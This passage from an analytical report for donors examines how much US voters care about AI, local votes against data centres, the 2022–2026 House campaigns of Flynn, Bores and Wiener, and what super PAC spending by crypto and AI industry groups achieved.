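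This is the campaigners' own account, and it doesn't prove that their leaflets decided those races. The three new senators account for only half of the six extra votes. The others must have come from further changes in membership, senators who changed their minds, or someone who had missed the first vote. The first bill failed by a single vote, so its supporters could have got it through the Senate a year earlier by persuading one opponent.

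## Surveys and ballot measures on how much voters care about AI

The New Hampshire leaflets could work only if some voters cared enough about smoking to base their vote for senator on it. Donors who want to try the same with AI need to know how many voters care that much about AI, and most polls don't measure this.

Polls about AI mostly measure whether people support a policy. A few measure how much AI matters to people compared with other issues, and hardly any measure whether AI changed whom they voted for.

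By itself, public support for strict AI rules gives a politician little reason to act, because supporters may still vote based on prices or immigration. If AI is important to them, they may change their vote, donate to a challenger or call their senator.

Voters' agreement can still affect how legislators vote on a bill that reaches the floor, as it did in New Mexico when legislators saw polls of their own districts. But voters who care little about AI won't punish a committee chair for keeping a bill from the floor.

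### What people agree with

Most Americans are uneasy about AI. AP-NORC, a polling centre that the Associated Press runs with a research institute, surveyed US adults in September 2026. About eight in ten called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Sixty-four per cent thought AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent thought the pace about right and 8 per cent thought it too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). In another September poll, half of voters said AI was moving too fast (Gold, 2026, *The public wants a say in AI development*).

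Pollsters also asked 1,007 likely voters online on 15 and 16 September, "Which do you prioritize most when it comes to AI?" Seventy-six per cent chose safety and 12 per cent chose innovation, with a margin of error of 4 points (*Trump and AI*, 2026). Republicans (73 per cent) were almost as likely to choose safety as Democrats (80 per cent).

This question requires a choice between safety and innovation but doesn't describe what people might give up for safety. When AP-NORC let people rate each goal separately, about half also called promoting innovation highly important. Someone who picks safety over innovation might change their mind if a safety rule delayed a useful product by a year.

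Many of these opinions also seem weak. In the same online poll, 29 per cent of respondents were unsure whether they approved of Trump's handling of AI policy, while 2 per cent were unsure about his performance as president.

Few polls ask about catastrophic risk directly, but *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports one that comes close, in which over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. Transformer, an AI policy publication, also polled voters in late 2026 and found that they want the next president to back an AI slowdown.

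Potential Democratic presidential candidates do not seem to feel much pressure to support a pause on AI. When reporters asked them in August whether they supported the pause Bernie Sanders had proposed, they avoided a direct answer, according to Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026). Some of them may answer differently now, since the leaders of several AI companies called for a slowdown in September.

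Polls from groups with a position on AI need more careful reading. *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails*, from AIPI, an advocacy group that wants regulation, reports that 81 per cent of voters in toss-up House districts supported regulatory guardrails and 8 per cent preferred no regulation. A "guardrail" could be anything from a reporting requirement to a ban, so a politician could satisfy most of these voters with a weak law. Harbath's *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* reports another poll, in which 81 per cent called it essential or important for 2028 presidential candidates to have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection, though some of them may care only about job protection.

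### How many people put AI first

Worry about AI was growing well before the midterms. In a late-2025 Fox News poll, 63 per cent of voters were extremely or very worried about it, up 7 points in two years. But very few people called it their top issue. McGuire's *The Coming AI Backlash* calls AI a "total nonfactor" in the 2024 presidential election and notes its absence from Gallup's tracking poll of the most important issues.

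By October 2026, 3 per cent of voters in an NBC News poll named AI data centres as the most important issue facing the country. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) points out that nobody would have given that answer in 2024. The rise is small, and it is hard to measure exactly because pollsters have not asked the same question each year. Since these voters named data centres, they may be worried more about electricity prices than about what AI models might do.

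### Why 56 per cent and 1 per cent can both be right

The issue looked much bigger on election day. Gage reports that 56 per cent of voters in NBC's exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Trahan cites exit polls like this as evidence that candidates who promised rules on AI won.

A week later, by contrast, Brent Buchanan of the Republican polling firm Cygnal said AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1 per cent (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

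| Poll | What voters had to judge | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NBC exit poll, November | Whether AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor | 56% said yes |
| NBC poll, October | The most important issue facing the country | 3% named AI data centres |
| Cygnal, after the election | What drove their vote | 1% named AI |

Much of the gap arises because the polls asked different questions. A voter can call prices, health care, immigration and data centres all major factors, but can rank only one of them first. NBC's question may also have been narrower than it sounds. Reason describes it as being about AI data centres, so someone who answered yes might have been thinking only of their electricity bill.

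An issue can also matter to people without changing their vote. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area, yet most of them voted for Republican candidates. Most voters who opposed data centres backed Democrats, but many would have done so anyway.

The exit poll is compatible with Hashim's judgement that AI decided few votes outside certain local contests. Suppose 56 of every 100 voters call AI a major factor, but 55 of those 56 would have voted the same way if nobody had mentioned it. AI then changed one vote in 100. If that voter switched from the Republican to the Democrat, the margin moved by 2 points, which would decide only a very close race.

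Voters also can't choose on AI if the candidates agree about it. *Reason* suggests this is why Democrats who featured data centres in their adverts tended to do worse than Democrats who did not, since Republicans had turned against data centres too. Another explanation is that Democrats used these adverts most in their hardest contests. The Tech Oversight Project's *The AI Election* (2026) reports adverts on "tech accountability" in every toss-up race for governor and 86 per cent of toss-up Senate races. That category includes data centres and children's safety online, and the group campaigns against big technology companies. Because the adverts were common in close races, comparing the two groups of Democrats shows little about whether the adverts worked, just as comparing what winners and losers spent shows little about whether spending wins votes.

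Irwin and colleagues think AI affected votes indirectly, through the economy, corruption and a sense that government serves the wealthy. The adverts fit this view, since their most common theme was a link between technology companies and the cost of living or corruption in Washington. A voter persuaded by such an advert might tell Cygnal that prices drove their vote, and neither poll could isolate AI's contribution.

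Politicians' beliefs about voters may affect their incentives as much as voters' actual behaviour does. Tech Oversight counted only two adverts by Democrats and their allies that mentioned Big Tech from 2020 to 2024. In 2026, candidates or their allies used tech accountability messages in 136 races. Two governors, Greg Abbott of Texas and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, became more sceptical of data centres as election day approached, according to Andrew Mamo, an adviser to Democratic campaigns whom Mills quotes. Mamo took this as a sign of public pressure but had not seen either governor's private polling. Shapiro won, but Abbott lost despite the shift.

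### The votes against data centres

On local ballots, voters could decide about data centres without choosing between parties. On 3 November they took the side of limiting data centres in 40 of 41 local measures across ten states. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, breaks the results down:

- Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them. These included five full bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums.
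- They rejected 13 measures that would have helped data centres or expressed support for them. Seven of these were non-binding.
- The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters turned down a new review requirement for data centres and some other developments.

These places were not a random sample of the country. Ohio alone had 21 of the measures, and a town is more likely to hold such a vote if a developer wants to build there or if residents have already organised. But opposition to data centres extends beyond those towns. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71 per cent of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor quoted by Mills, saw little difference in how Democratic and Republican areas voted on the measures.

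Most of the objections to data centres were local. Trapnell lists water and electricity demand, land use, noise from cooling systems and generators, and strain on the grid. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) emphasises utility costs and pollution. A company could meet most of these objections by paying for its own clean power, recycling its water and building somewhere remote, but its models would be just as dangerous.

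The votes on data centres are therefore weak evidence of demand for action on catastrophic risk, though they may reflect more than concerns about bills and water. Persily thinks wider anxiety about AI affects how people see data centres. In Buchanan's focus groups, people called them "soulless", and some wondered whether they would expand surveillance. Mamo heard from voters who were angrier that the world seemed to be slipping out of their control than about any one thing AI had done. Such voters might welcome strict rules for AI developers, but a zoning vote can't show whether they would.

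Restrictions on data centres could still slow frontier AI, whatever voters intended. Hashim reports that after the election, Goldman Sachs warned investors that short-term moratoriums might affect about 45 per cent of the planned growth in US data-centre capacity. A donor who thinks researchers need more time to make AI safe might value such a delay highly. However, the delay would be less valuable if companies built abroad instead, and it would not require anyone to test a model.

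### Whether public anger helps AI safety laws

One view is that this anger helps get action on AI risk, whatever its cause, because AI companies can block laws more easily when politicians see them as popular or harmless. Cygnal's respondents named AI companies and data centres among the industries Democrats should crack down on, alongside health insurers and drug companies. A legislator who already wants mandatory testing can cite that anger to defend their position. Trahan does something similar when she starts from the data-centre votes and exit polls, then argues that Congress should first turn an emerging bipartisan consensus on catastrophic risk into law.

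The AP-NORC survey gives this view some support, since about as many people called human control of AI highly important as said the same of protecting workers. They did not treat catastrophic risk as a distraction from more familiar problems. In *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*, Sanders and Schneier (2026) argued in March that local opposition to data centres could grow into a national movement, and urged organisers to broaden it to other harms from AI. The harms they list include job loss, concentrated corporate power and damage to journalism and education, but not catastrophe.

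That list also shows why public anger might pull politicians towards other AI issues. Congress has limited time, and Irwin and colleagues argue that the new Democratic majority needs AI policies that people will feel in their daily lives. Voters would notice a cut in their electricity bills, but not a disaster that was prevented because an evaluator stopped a dangerous model from being released.

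Politicians already seem to be moving in this direction. The one AI measure that looked capable of passing Congress before the midterms was about electricity costs. The platforms of the Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia included hard-line positions on data centres, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026) reports that a poll for the advocacy group Climate Power gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on AI data centres among battleground voters. But in the September AP-NORC survey, few people thought either party was better at handling AI. If both results are right, Democrats have more to gain from talking about data centres than about AI in general.

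So far, there is stronger evidence that public anger about AI draws politicians to issues other than safety, because it includes what candidates put in their adverts and platforms. The evidence that anger helps pass AI safety rules is mostly polling, plus the hopes of legislators such as Trahan who already supported those rules. Anger probably makes it harder for AI companies to block a bill, but it gives Congress little reason to choose mandatory testing over cheaper electricity.

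Supporters of AI safety laws could respond by putting testing requirements and measures to lower bills in one legislative package. Legislators who voted against testing would then also be voting against lower bills, which their constituents would notice. But a broader package attracts more opponents, and if its sponsors have to cut something to get it passed, voters would miss testing least.

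## Candidates who ran on AI safety

Donors who worry about catastrophic risks have backed candidates who share that worry, despite voters' limited interest in AI. Three of those candidates ran for open seats in the US House. Carrick Flynn lost a Democratic primary in Oregon in 2022, Alex Bores lost one in Manhattan in June 2026, and Scott Wiener won Nancy Pelosi's seat in San Francisco in November 2026. Bores and Wiener both faced opponents who also wanted to regulate AI, which makes it harder to say what the donors stood to gain by backing them.

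### Carrick Flynn in Oregon

Oregon's 6th district was new in 2022 and looked nearly ideal for outside spending. It had no incumbent, nine Democrats were running, and few voters knew much about any of them. Flynn grew up in the area and later worked in several countries in Africa and Asia. He co-founded the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group, and wrote about superintelligent AI with the philosopher Nick Bostrom. But his campaign emphasised preventing pandemics and said little about AI. Many of his supporters came from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as they can with their time and money.

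Most of the money came from Sam Bankman-Fried, who then ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and belonged to the same movement. His super PAC, Protect Our Future, spent more than $10 million on the race. A local Democratic organiser recalled that an hour of television often had three adverts for Flynn. BOLD PAC, the campaign arm of Hispanic Democrats in Congress, spent about $1 million supporting Andrea Salinas, a third-term state legislator. Salinas won with about 37 per cent of the vote to Flynn's 18 per cent.

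Flynn got about 13,000 votes, so even if Protect Our Future had won him all of them, it would have paid more than $750 for each. Sides and colleagues estimated a cost of $200 per vote in Senate races. At that rate, its $10 million should have bought 50,000 votes, in a primary where only about 71,000 people voted. Cost estimates from studies of ordinary advertising clearly don't hold when a super PAC spends this much in a race this small.

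The money also became a reason to vote against Flynn. His opponents and a local news outlet portrayed him as the crypto industry's candidate, although he seems to have cared little about crypto. He was easy to attack because he had moved back to Oregon only in 2020 and had voted in 2 of the previous 30 elections. The organiser counted fewer than ten donations to him from Oregonians outside his family, compared with more than 750 for Salinas. Nobody focused much on his work on superintelligent AI or his links to effective altruism.

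One of Flynn's supporters published a list of lessons as soon as the result was clear. The main advice was to hold local office first, get to know local politicians years in advance, and vote in every election. Bankman-Fried had also given one or two million dollars each to five candidates in other states who had more experience than Flynn. Their opponents called them tools of crypto too, but the attacks mostly failed. The supporter thought experience had protected them. It may have, but they also received at most a fifth as much as Flynn, so their voters had less reason to wonder who was funding them.

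The supporter also guessed that more than 30 per cent of American effective altruists would have at least a 20 per cent chance of winning a seat in Congress if they committed to a local community and practised speaking like politicians. A distant second place after more than $10 million of advertising is very weak evidence for that estimate.

The list was more useful in explaining that even betting odds do not imply a close race, because bettors also give even odds when they have no idea who will win. Late in the campaign, a betting market gave Flynn and Salinas about a 50 per cent chance each, and some supporters concluded that the race would be close enough for small donations to decide it. But there were few polls, and many voters had not yet chosen either of the two leading candidates, so a lopsided result was always quite likely. Donors need to know the chance of a narrow loss, and they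 cannot learn much about it from even odds.

Flynn's campaign had received about 450 contributions from outside Oregon, many of them for the legal maximum. The organiser thought this money would have done more to prevent pandemics if the donors had used it to lobby Salinas about the subject. The supporter was not convinced, and neither had evidence about what lobbying Salinas would have achieved. Donors could still have approached Salinas after she won, though they would have had to explain why a super PAC on their side had paid for adverts attacking her.

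FTX collapsed six months after the primary. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in 2023, and prosecutors said he had used customers' money for political donations. Later candidates who cared about AI risk therefore had to find other donors, many of whom worked for AI companies.

### Alex Bores in Manhattan

Unlike Flynn, Bores held local office, representing part of the East Side of Manhattan in the New York State Assembly, where he sponsored the RAISE Act. He entered the race for the 12th congressional district in October 2025 and raised $1.2 million on the first day, apparently a record for a House candidate, according to Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun*. Many readers of an online forum about AI risk said they had given him the $7,000 maximum.

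This early fundraising did not scare off rivals. Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, entered in November, and the lawyer George Conway followed in January. The strongest rival was Micah Lasher, who represented the Upper West Side in the Assembly and had once worked for Jerry Nadler, the retiring congressman. Nadler endorsed Lasher on 9 February, according to Ballotpedia's *Micah Lasher (D) defeated Alex Bores (D)* (2026).

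Leading the Future had made Bores its top target by mid-February. It had already spent $1.1 million attacking him when Public First's Democratic super PAC came to his defence with $450,000, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026).

Leading the Future's attacks may have helped Bores. Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before the group got involved, and that the backlash "elevated Bores to within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat" (Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*). Bores was a state legislator whom few people outside one neighbourhood knew, but reporters across the country wrote about him after he became the candidate AI billionaires wanted to stop.

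Calvin works for a group that campaigns for AI regulation, and the rise has other possible explanations. Little-known candidates in a crowded race often start in single digits and gain support once they begin to advertise. Bores also had a great deal of help, which makes it impossible to separate the effect of the attacks from the effect of the money spent in response. If Leading the Future had ignored him, Public First might have spent much less to support him.

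Counts of that money vary:

| Spending | Amount | Who counted |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety groups and their allies, for Bores | $18–19 million | Fortune, Politico |
| Public First's network alone, for Bores | About $13 million | NOTUS |
| Leading the Future's network, against Bores | $6–8 million | Mission Local, Fortune |
| A super PAC backed by Michael Bloomberg, for Lasher | $10 million | NOTUS |

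Fortune's *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) gives the highest figures for both sides. City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* cites Politico's slightly lower total for Bores, which includes a super PAC funded by the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* covers Public First's network separately. The San Francisco news site Mission Local found only $6 million of spending against Bores by Think Big, Leading the Future's Democratic arm, in federal filings up to June 2026.

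OpenAI employees gave money to help Bores while their company's president was funding the campaign against him, so it is misleading to describe the race as a fight between two companies. Sixteen of them gave $86,000 directly to his campaign, and others gave more than $400,000 to two outside groups that supported him, according to Mission Local. Anthropic's staff gave far more. But a spokesman for Public First said that $20 million from Anthropic itself was only for educating the public about AI policy, according to an article posted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office. That restriction may not have mattered much, because using Anthropic's money for education would leave the group more of its other donors' money to spend on elections.

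Lasher won the Democratic primary with 39 per cent of the vote, ahead of Bores on 35 per cent and Schlossberg on 11 per cent, according to City & State. These figures are from when 98 per cent of ballot scanners had reported. The district is so Democratic that the primary winner was almost certain to go to Congress.

The two leading candidates had roughly equal help from outside groups. Bores lost the House race despite $19 million in outside support, but subtracting the spending against him leaves a net advantage of $11–13 million, and Bloomberg's $10 million for Lasher cancelled most of that. The four-point margin between the candidates is about what one would expect if the money had worked equally well on both sides.

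Local loyalties probably did more to decide the race. Lasher had the support of two former bosses, Governor Kathy Hochul and Nadler, who had represented the Upper West Side for more than three decades. City & State listed the West Side first among the night's winners. A volunteer for Lasher gave Gothamist ordinary reasons for backing him, saying that Lasher knew the most about policy and would be the most effective of the candidates. AI seems to have mattered less. In a national survey of more than 6,000 people that Rogelberg cites, it ranked 29th in importance out of 39 issues, even after rising faster than any other.

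### What Bores would have added

Axios reports that Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centres. After winning, he promised to pursue much the same AI agenda as Bores and told the two big AI companies that he "won't be taking my cues from either of you". Donors who had opposed him because they wanted another vote for strict AI rules therefore got one anyway.

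When Bores lost, his backers lost a possible champion in Congress. Bores wrote and negotiated the RAISE Act, while Lasher added his name to it, and a member who has already fought the industry over one AI bill is more likely to spend years on the next. That could matter a lot when Congress settles the details of a law. But Bores would have been one of 435 representatives, and few members pass anything important in their first term.

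The value of a donation to Bores depends on who would win otherwise, as well as on how good Bores is. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a donor values having Bores in the seat at 100, Lasher at 70, and someone with no interest in AI at 20. A donation that raises Bores's chance of winning by 5 percentage points is worth 1.5 if the alternative is Lasher (5 per cent of 30) and 4 if it is the uninterested candidate (5 per cent of 80), nearly three times as much.

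Public First may also have spent so much to show other politicians that it would defend them if they took on the industry. Lasher's views on AI hardly mattered for that purpose.

The spending may also have made lobbying harder. AI safety groups now have to work with Lasher, a congressman who beat their candidate and criticised their largest corporate donor in his victory speech. He may not hold the spending against them, since he already agrees with much of what they want. If he had been undecided about AI, it could have done serious harm.

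### Scott Wiener in San Francisco

Wiener was the strongest candidate of the three before any AI money arrived. He had passed more than 100 state laws on a wide range of subjects, according to Transformer. One was SB 53, California's frontier AI law, which he got through in 2025 after the governor vetoed his more ambitious SB 1047 in 2024. He entered the race before Pelosi announced her retirement, which made some AI safety donors prefer Bores at first. Mission Local reports that he started early because he was alarmed by the large crowd at an event for Saikat Chakrabarti, a rich former aide to Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez.

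California puts all candidates into one primary and sends the top two to the general election, whatever their party. In June, Wiener came first with 41 per cent. Connie Chan, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors whom Pelosi had endorsed two weeks earlier, got 30 per cent. Chakrabarti, who had spent at least $8.8 million, nearly all of it his own money, got 18 per cent.

AI-related donations were a small part of Wiener's funding in that primary. Mission Local (2026) reported that his campaign had raised $3.9 million by mid-May. Federal filings up to June show about $312,000 from employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, equal to about 8 per cent of the mid-May total. Counting donors elsewhere who cared about AI risk would raise that share, but some of the employees may have supported Wiener for his work on housing. The Real Deal (2026) found that the property industry also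 backed him heavily.

Public First Action also gave $500,000 to Abundant Future, a super PAC that paid for canvassing for Wiener and spent $764,000 attacking Chakrabarti. The super PAC's other donors included Larsen and several well-known technology executives and investors. Many of them had reasons to support Wiener that were unrelated to AI safety. The Intercept (2026) notes that he opposed two proposed wealth taxes, one on California's billionaires and one on San Francisco's richest businesses, which suited two of the top donors to a super PAC backing him.

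It isn't clear that attacking Chakrabarti helped Wiener. Wiener was likely to reach the general election anyway, so the attacks mainly affected who would face him there. Chan and Chakrabarti were level in the polls in May. Helping to eliminate Chakrabarti spared Wiener an opponent who could spend millions of his own money, but left him facing one backed by Pelosi and most of the city's unions. Chakrabarti then endorsed Chan and gave her his canvassers and some of his money.

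Chan raised more than Wiener from July to September, but Wiener still led by $3 million overall (Gilman and Zhou, 2026, *Connie Chan ramps up fundraising, but Scott Wiener still dominant*). In October, Public First Action reportedly put another $3 million toward supporting him. Zhou suggested that this might be more than Chan's whole campaign had received (2026, *AI-funded group backs Scott Wiener for Congress with stunning $3 million gift*). Wiener led by 57 per cent to 43 in the first election-night results, which covered 29 per cent of the votes, and he went on to win.

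AI safety money accounted for only part of Wiener's spending advantage over Chan. Zhou and Gilman (2026) report in *Scott Wiener's experience, money, head start put Connie Chan in a hole* that campaign filings show at least $18 million of spending behind Wiener and $5 million behind Chan. Public First Action's two contributions totaled $3.5 million. Without them, Wiener would still have had almost three times as much behind him as Chan did.

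AI safety donors helped Wiener, but he would very probably have won without them. At $200 per vote, $3.5 million would add 17,500 votes. If 300,000 people voted, that is about 6 percentage points, while Wiener's early lead was 14. Each additional vote probably costs more than $200 once a candidate's supporters have already spent many millions, as Flynn's result suggests.

AI as an issue is harder to assess. In *Scott Wiener and Connie Chan both want to rein in AI*, Pho (2026) reports that canvassers in the race had to learn how to answer voters' questions about it. San Francisco is home to OpenAI and Anthropic, so people there had more reason than most to ask. But Wiener and Chan both wanted to regulate AI, though they disagreed about how, so voters who simply wanted regulation could choose either.

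In an October debate, Chan instead questioned whether Wiener could be independent after an AI-backed group had spent millions to help him. Wiener answered that he had already regulated the industry (Zhou 2026, *Scott Wiener, Connie Chan spar over AI at debate*). Flynn could not say the same about crypto when his opponents asked about it.

### Comparing the three campaigns

| | Flynn | Bores | Wiener |
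|---|---|---|---|
| Elected office before running | None | State Assembly | State Senate |
| Main source of outside money | One crypto billionaire | AI safety groups, Larsen | Technology, AI safety and LGBTQ groups |
| Outside help compared with main rival | Far more | About equal | Far more |
| Attack on the donors | Tool of crypto | Victor rejected both AI camps | Not independent of AI money |
| Main rival's view of the donors' cause | No special interest | Similar | Similar, with different methods |
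| Result | Lost by 2 to 1 | Lost by 4 points | Won |

The three races support the advice to choose candidates with local roots. Flynn and Chakrabarti had never held elected office, and each finished with 18 per cent despite having millions of dollars behind them. Everyone who beat them already held office locally. But Bores and Chan had local roots and still lost. Retiring members endorsed both Lasher, who won in Manhattan, and Chan, who lost in San Francisco.

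The Bores and Wiener races are less helpful on when to give, because nobody knows how either would have gone with the same money at a different time. Bores got an unusual amount of money on his first day, but his largest outside supporters became involved after his opponents had spent three or four months shaping how voters saw the race. Wiener received $3 million in October, when adverts tend to work best, but he was already ahead. In both cases a donor might have done more by giving earlier, before the outcome was clear and before other groups had spent millions.

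Every race included criticism of rich donors, whether they supported or opposed AI regulation. Leading the Future's attacks let Bores present himself as the industry's enemy, but Lasher could still present himself as independent of both sides. A candidate who takes millions from people at AI companies needs a record of standing up to those companies, and even then some voters will be suspicious. Donations from a few hundred individuals are probably less of a liability than one enormous gift, though the candidates in these races differed in too many other ways to test this.

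Seats that are easier to win may also be ones where winning changes less. Flynn cared about pandemics far more than his rivals did, so his victory would have made a large difference to that cause, but voters had no particular reason to choose him for it. Voters in Manhattan and San Francisco were willing to support a candidate known for regulating AI, so other ambitious Democrats there had also come out for regulation, as Downs's theory predicts. The districts most likely to elect an AI safety candidate are therefore often those where the runner-up would have voted in much the same way. A better target would be a district where voters would accept such a candidate but the leading rival is close to the AI industry.

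None of these campaigns had a comparison group, so we can't use them to estimate the effect of an extra $1 million. Three races are also too few to give a useful estimate of how often such candidates win. Even if each had the same chance of winning, one win in three would be compatible with a chance anywhere from about 1 to 91 per cent. All three candidates were Democrats whose hardest contest was against another Democrat. A Republican who ran on AI safety might face different attacks, especially with Trump opposed to strict rules. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, won a state Senate race in June after the White House had pressed him to drop an AI transparency bill, according to Axios, but a state race in Utah is far smaller and cheaper than any of these.

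Wiener has not yet voted in Congress, so the most important part of the case for electing him is untested. Lasher will be a useful comparison because both are former state legislators from safe Democratic seats who favour AI regulation, but only Wiener made it a central part of his career. If Wiener spends the next two years getting AI clauses into other members' bills while Lasher mostly votes for them, that would be some evidence that electing someone who prioritises AI regulation achieves more than electing someone who only supports it. It would not show how much of the difference came from Wiener's concern about AI and how much from his legislative skill, as he had already passed more than 100 laws.

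## Super PAC spending as reward and threat

A commentator quoted in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) thought that one of the main aims of the super PACs in the fight over Alex Bores was to send a message to other candidates who might take a position on AI rules. If those candidates listen, judging election spending by the cost of winning a seat misses much of what it can achieve.

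### How a few races can influence many legislators

A super PAC can reward legislators by advertising for those who are likely to win anyway. They don't need the help but may be grateful for it. The studies of donations suggest that this gratitude leads to a meeting with a senior person more often than to a changed vote.

Threats can influence more legislators than rewards for the same spending, because a group has to attack only a few people to worry many others. Suppose a group has $50 million and needs $5 million to put one incumbent in danger, so it can attack ten. If 200 legislators support a bill the group dislikes, each faces a 5 per cent risk of attack. If only ten support it, all ten should expect to be attacked. The threat is therefore greatest for the first few legislators who take up an issue and weakens as others join them.

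A threat that everyone obeys also costs nothing, since the group can keep its money for the next election.

The adverts don't have to mention AI, because other politicians will learn why a group is attacking someone even if voters never do. By August the Tech Oversight Project had catalogued more than 175 adverts from AI-funded groups, and most did not discuss AI, according to the Arizona Capitol Times (2026). Leading the Future's network attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data company whose co-founder Joe Lonsdale is one of the group's donors. The forum post *Consider supporting Alex Bores* argues that the network avoided AI because its position on the issue was so unpopular.

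Those politicians can't see how the race would have gone without the money. A group can become feared for a defeat it did not cause, so it has a reason to attack opponents who are already losing and support allies who are already winning.

### Crypto's two victims in 2024

Fairshake, a super PAC funded mainly by cryptocurrency companies and investors, made this strategy famous. It spent about $10 million against Representative Katie Porter, who lost California's Senate primary in March 2024. That autumn it spent about $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, who chaired the committee that handles financial regulation, and he lost too.

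Porter would almost certainly have lost anyway. She finished third, about 1.2 million votes short of the second place she needed to reach the general election, and at $200 a vote, $10 million would buy only 50,000 votes.

The money could have mattered more in Ohio, where Brown lost by about 206,000 votes. At the same price per vote, $40 million would buy 200,000 votes. But the two sides spent hundreds of millions of dollars on that race, so each extra advert probably did much less than usual. Trump won Ohio by 11 points on the same day, and Jon Tester, another Democratic senator from a Republican state, also lost. Fairshake still took credit for Brown's defeat, saying that "thanks to our efforts, he will be leaving the Senate" (Molly White, 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*).

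Few voters seem to have been thinking about crypto. The exchange Coinbase claimed there were 50 million potential crypto voters, but Fortune (2024) points out that the industry's super PACs avoided the subject in their adverts.

### Whether the spending produced the GENIUS Act

In July 2025 Trump signed the GENIUS Act, which sets federal rules for stablecoins, digital tokens meant to keep a fixed value such as one dollar. The crypto industry wanted the law because it made the business more respectable. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) calls the law a result of Fairshake's spending, which it puts at $200 million.

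The Senate vote gives this some support. The bill's backers needed at least seven Democrats to end a filibuster, and 18 voted for the final version. They included Ruben Gallego and Elissa Slotkin. Fairshake had spent about $10 million supporting each of them in 2024. Members who had just seen Brown lose had a reason not to fight the industry over a subject few of their voters followed.

But there are other good explanations for the law:

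- A House committee had already approved a stablecoin bill in July 2023, months before Fairshake attacked Porter.
- Trump had campaigned as a friend of crypto, his family's company launched a stablecoin in spring 2025, and his party controlled both chambers.
- Senate Democrats blocked the bill in May 2025 and let it through only after changes, so they were not too frightened to bargain.
- Fairshake probably chose to support Gallego and Slotkin because they were already open to its views.

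Some stablecoin law would probably have passed under Trump without Fairshake. Its spending may have sped up the law's passage, won over more Democrats and made the terms friendlier to the industry, but nobody has isolated any of these effects. A study could check whether Democrats facing difficult elections were more likely to vote for the bill than otherwise similar Democrats in safe seats.

AI safety groups would find the strategy harder to copy. Crypto companies asked for something the president wanted and most voters ignored. Groups seeking mandatory testing of frontier models face a sceptical president and an industry with its own lobbyists and super PACs.

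### Brown's return and Fairshake's win rate

In 2026 Brown ran against the Republican Jon Husted in a special election for Ohio's other Senate seat. The crypto industry spent $64 million to stop Brown, but he won. White (2026) reports in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* that the industry had never spent so much on one race. The article also quotes Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, as saying in 2024 that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career".

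A Fairshake spokesman told an industry newsletter that the group had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or about 92 per cent. White counts slightly differently and divides the races by how close they were:

| Type of race | Fairshake's side won | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Its candidate was a clear or likely favourite | 74 of 74 | 100% |
| Competitive | 10 of 18 | 56% |
| All | 84 of 92 | 91% |

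Fairshake's high overall win rate comes almost entirely from the 74 races that its candidates were expected to win. Any group that supported those candidates would have had a perfect record, however little it gave. About half of Fairshake's $154.5 million in spending supported the losing side, mostly in Ohio.

Crypto money did better in competitive primaries and runoffs, where $30.8 million of the $48.5 million the industry spent supported winners. This fits the experiments that found voters easier to persuade when they cannot choose by party, but it would also fit if the industry was just good at spotting strong candidates.

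White thinks legislators now have much less reason to fear Fairshake. That is probably right, since they have seen someone survive the industry's largest attack. But an exceptionally good year for Democrats helped Brown in 2026, and a strong Republican year in Ohio hurt him in 2024, so neither result shows how many votes the money changed. A Republican who opposed the industry in a bad year for Republicans might still be at serious risk of losing.

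### What the AI groups won and lost

The AI groups put most of their money into primaries. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that the Leading the Future and Public First networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million for or against Bores. By late October, only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections.

According to CNBC, in primaries held by early July, 25 of the 26 candidates that Leading the Future supported won, as did all those that Public First supported except Bores. Like Fairshake's win rate, these results are little evidence of the spending's effect unless one knows how many of the candidates were already ahead.

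Gage lists the groups' main results in November:

| Group | Candidates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future, competitive races | Supported the Republicans Darline Graham, Aaron Flint and Laurie Buckhout | All lost |
| Public First, Democrats | Supported Manny Rutinel, Brian Poindexter, Bob Brooks and Scott Wiener | All won |
| Public First, Republicans | Supported Carlos De La Cruz, Rhett Marques, Scott Singer, Alex Mealer and Senator Pete Ricketts | Only Ricketts won |
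| Tomorrow Together | Attacked six Republicans | All six lost |
| Guardrails Alliance | Attacked four Republicans and one Democrat | All five lost |

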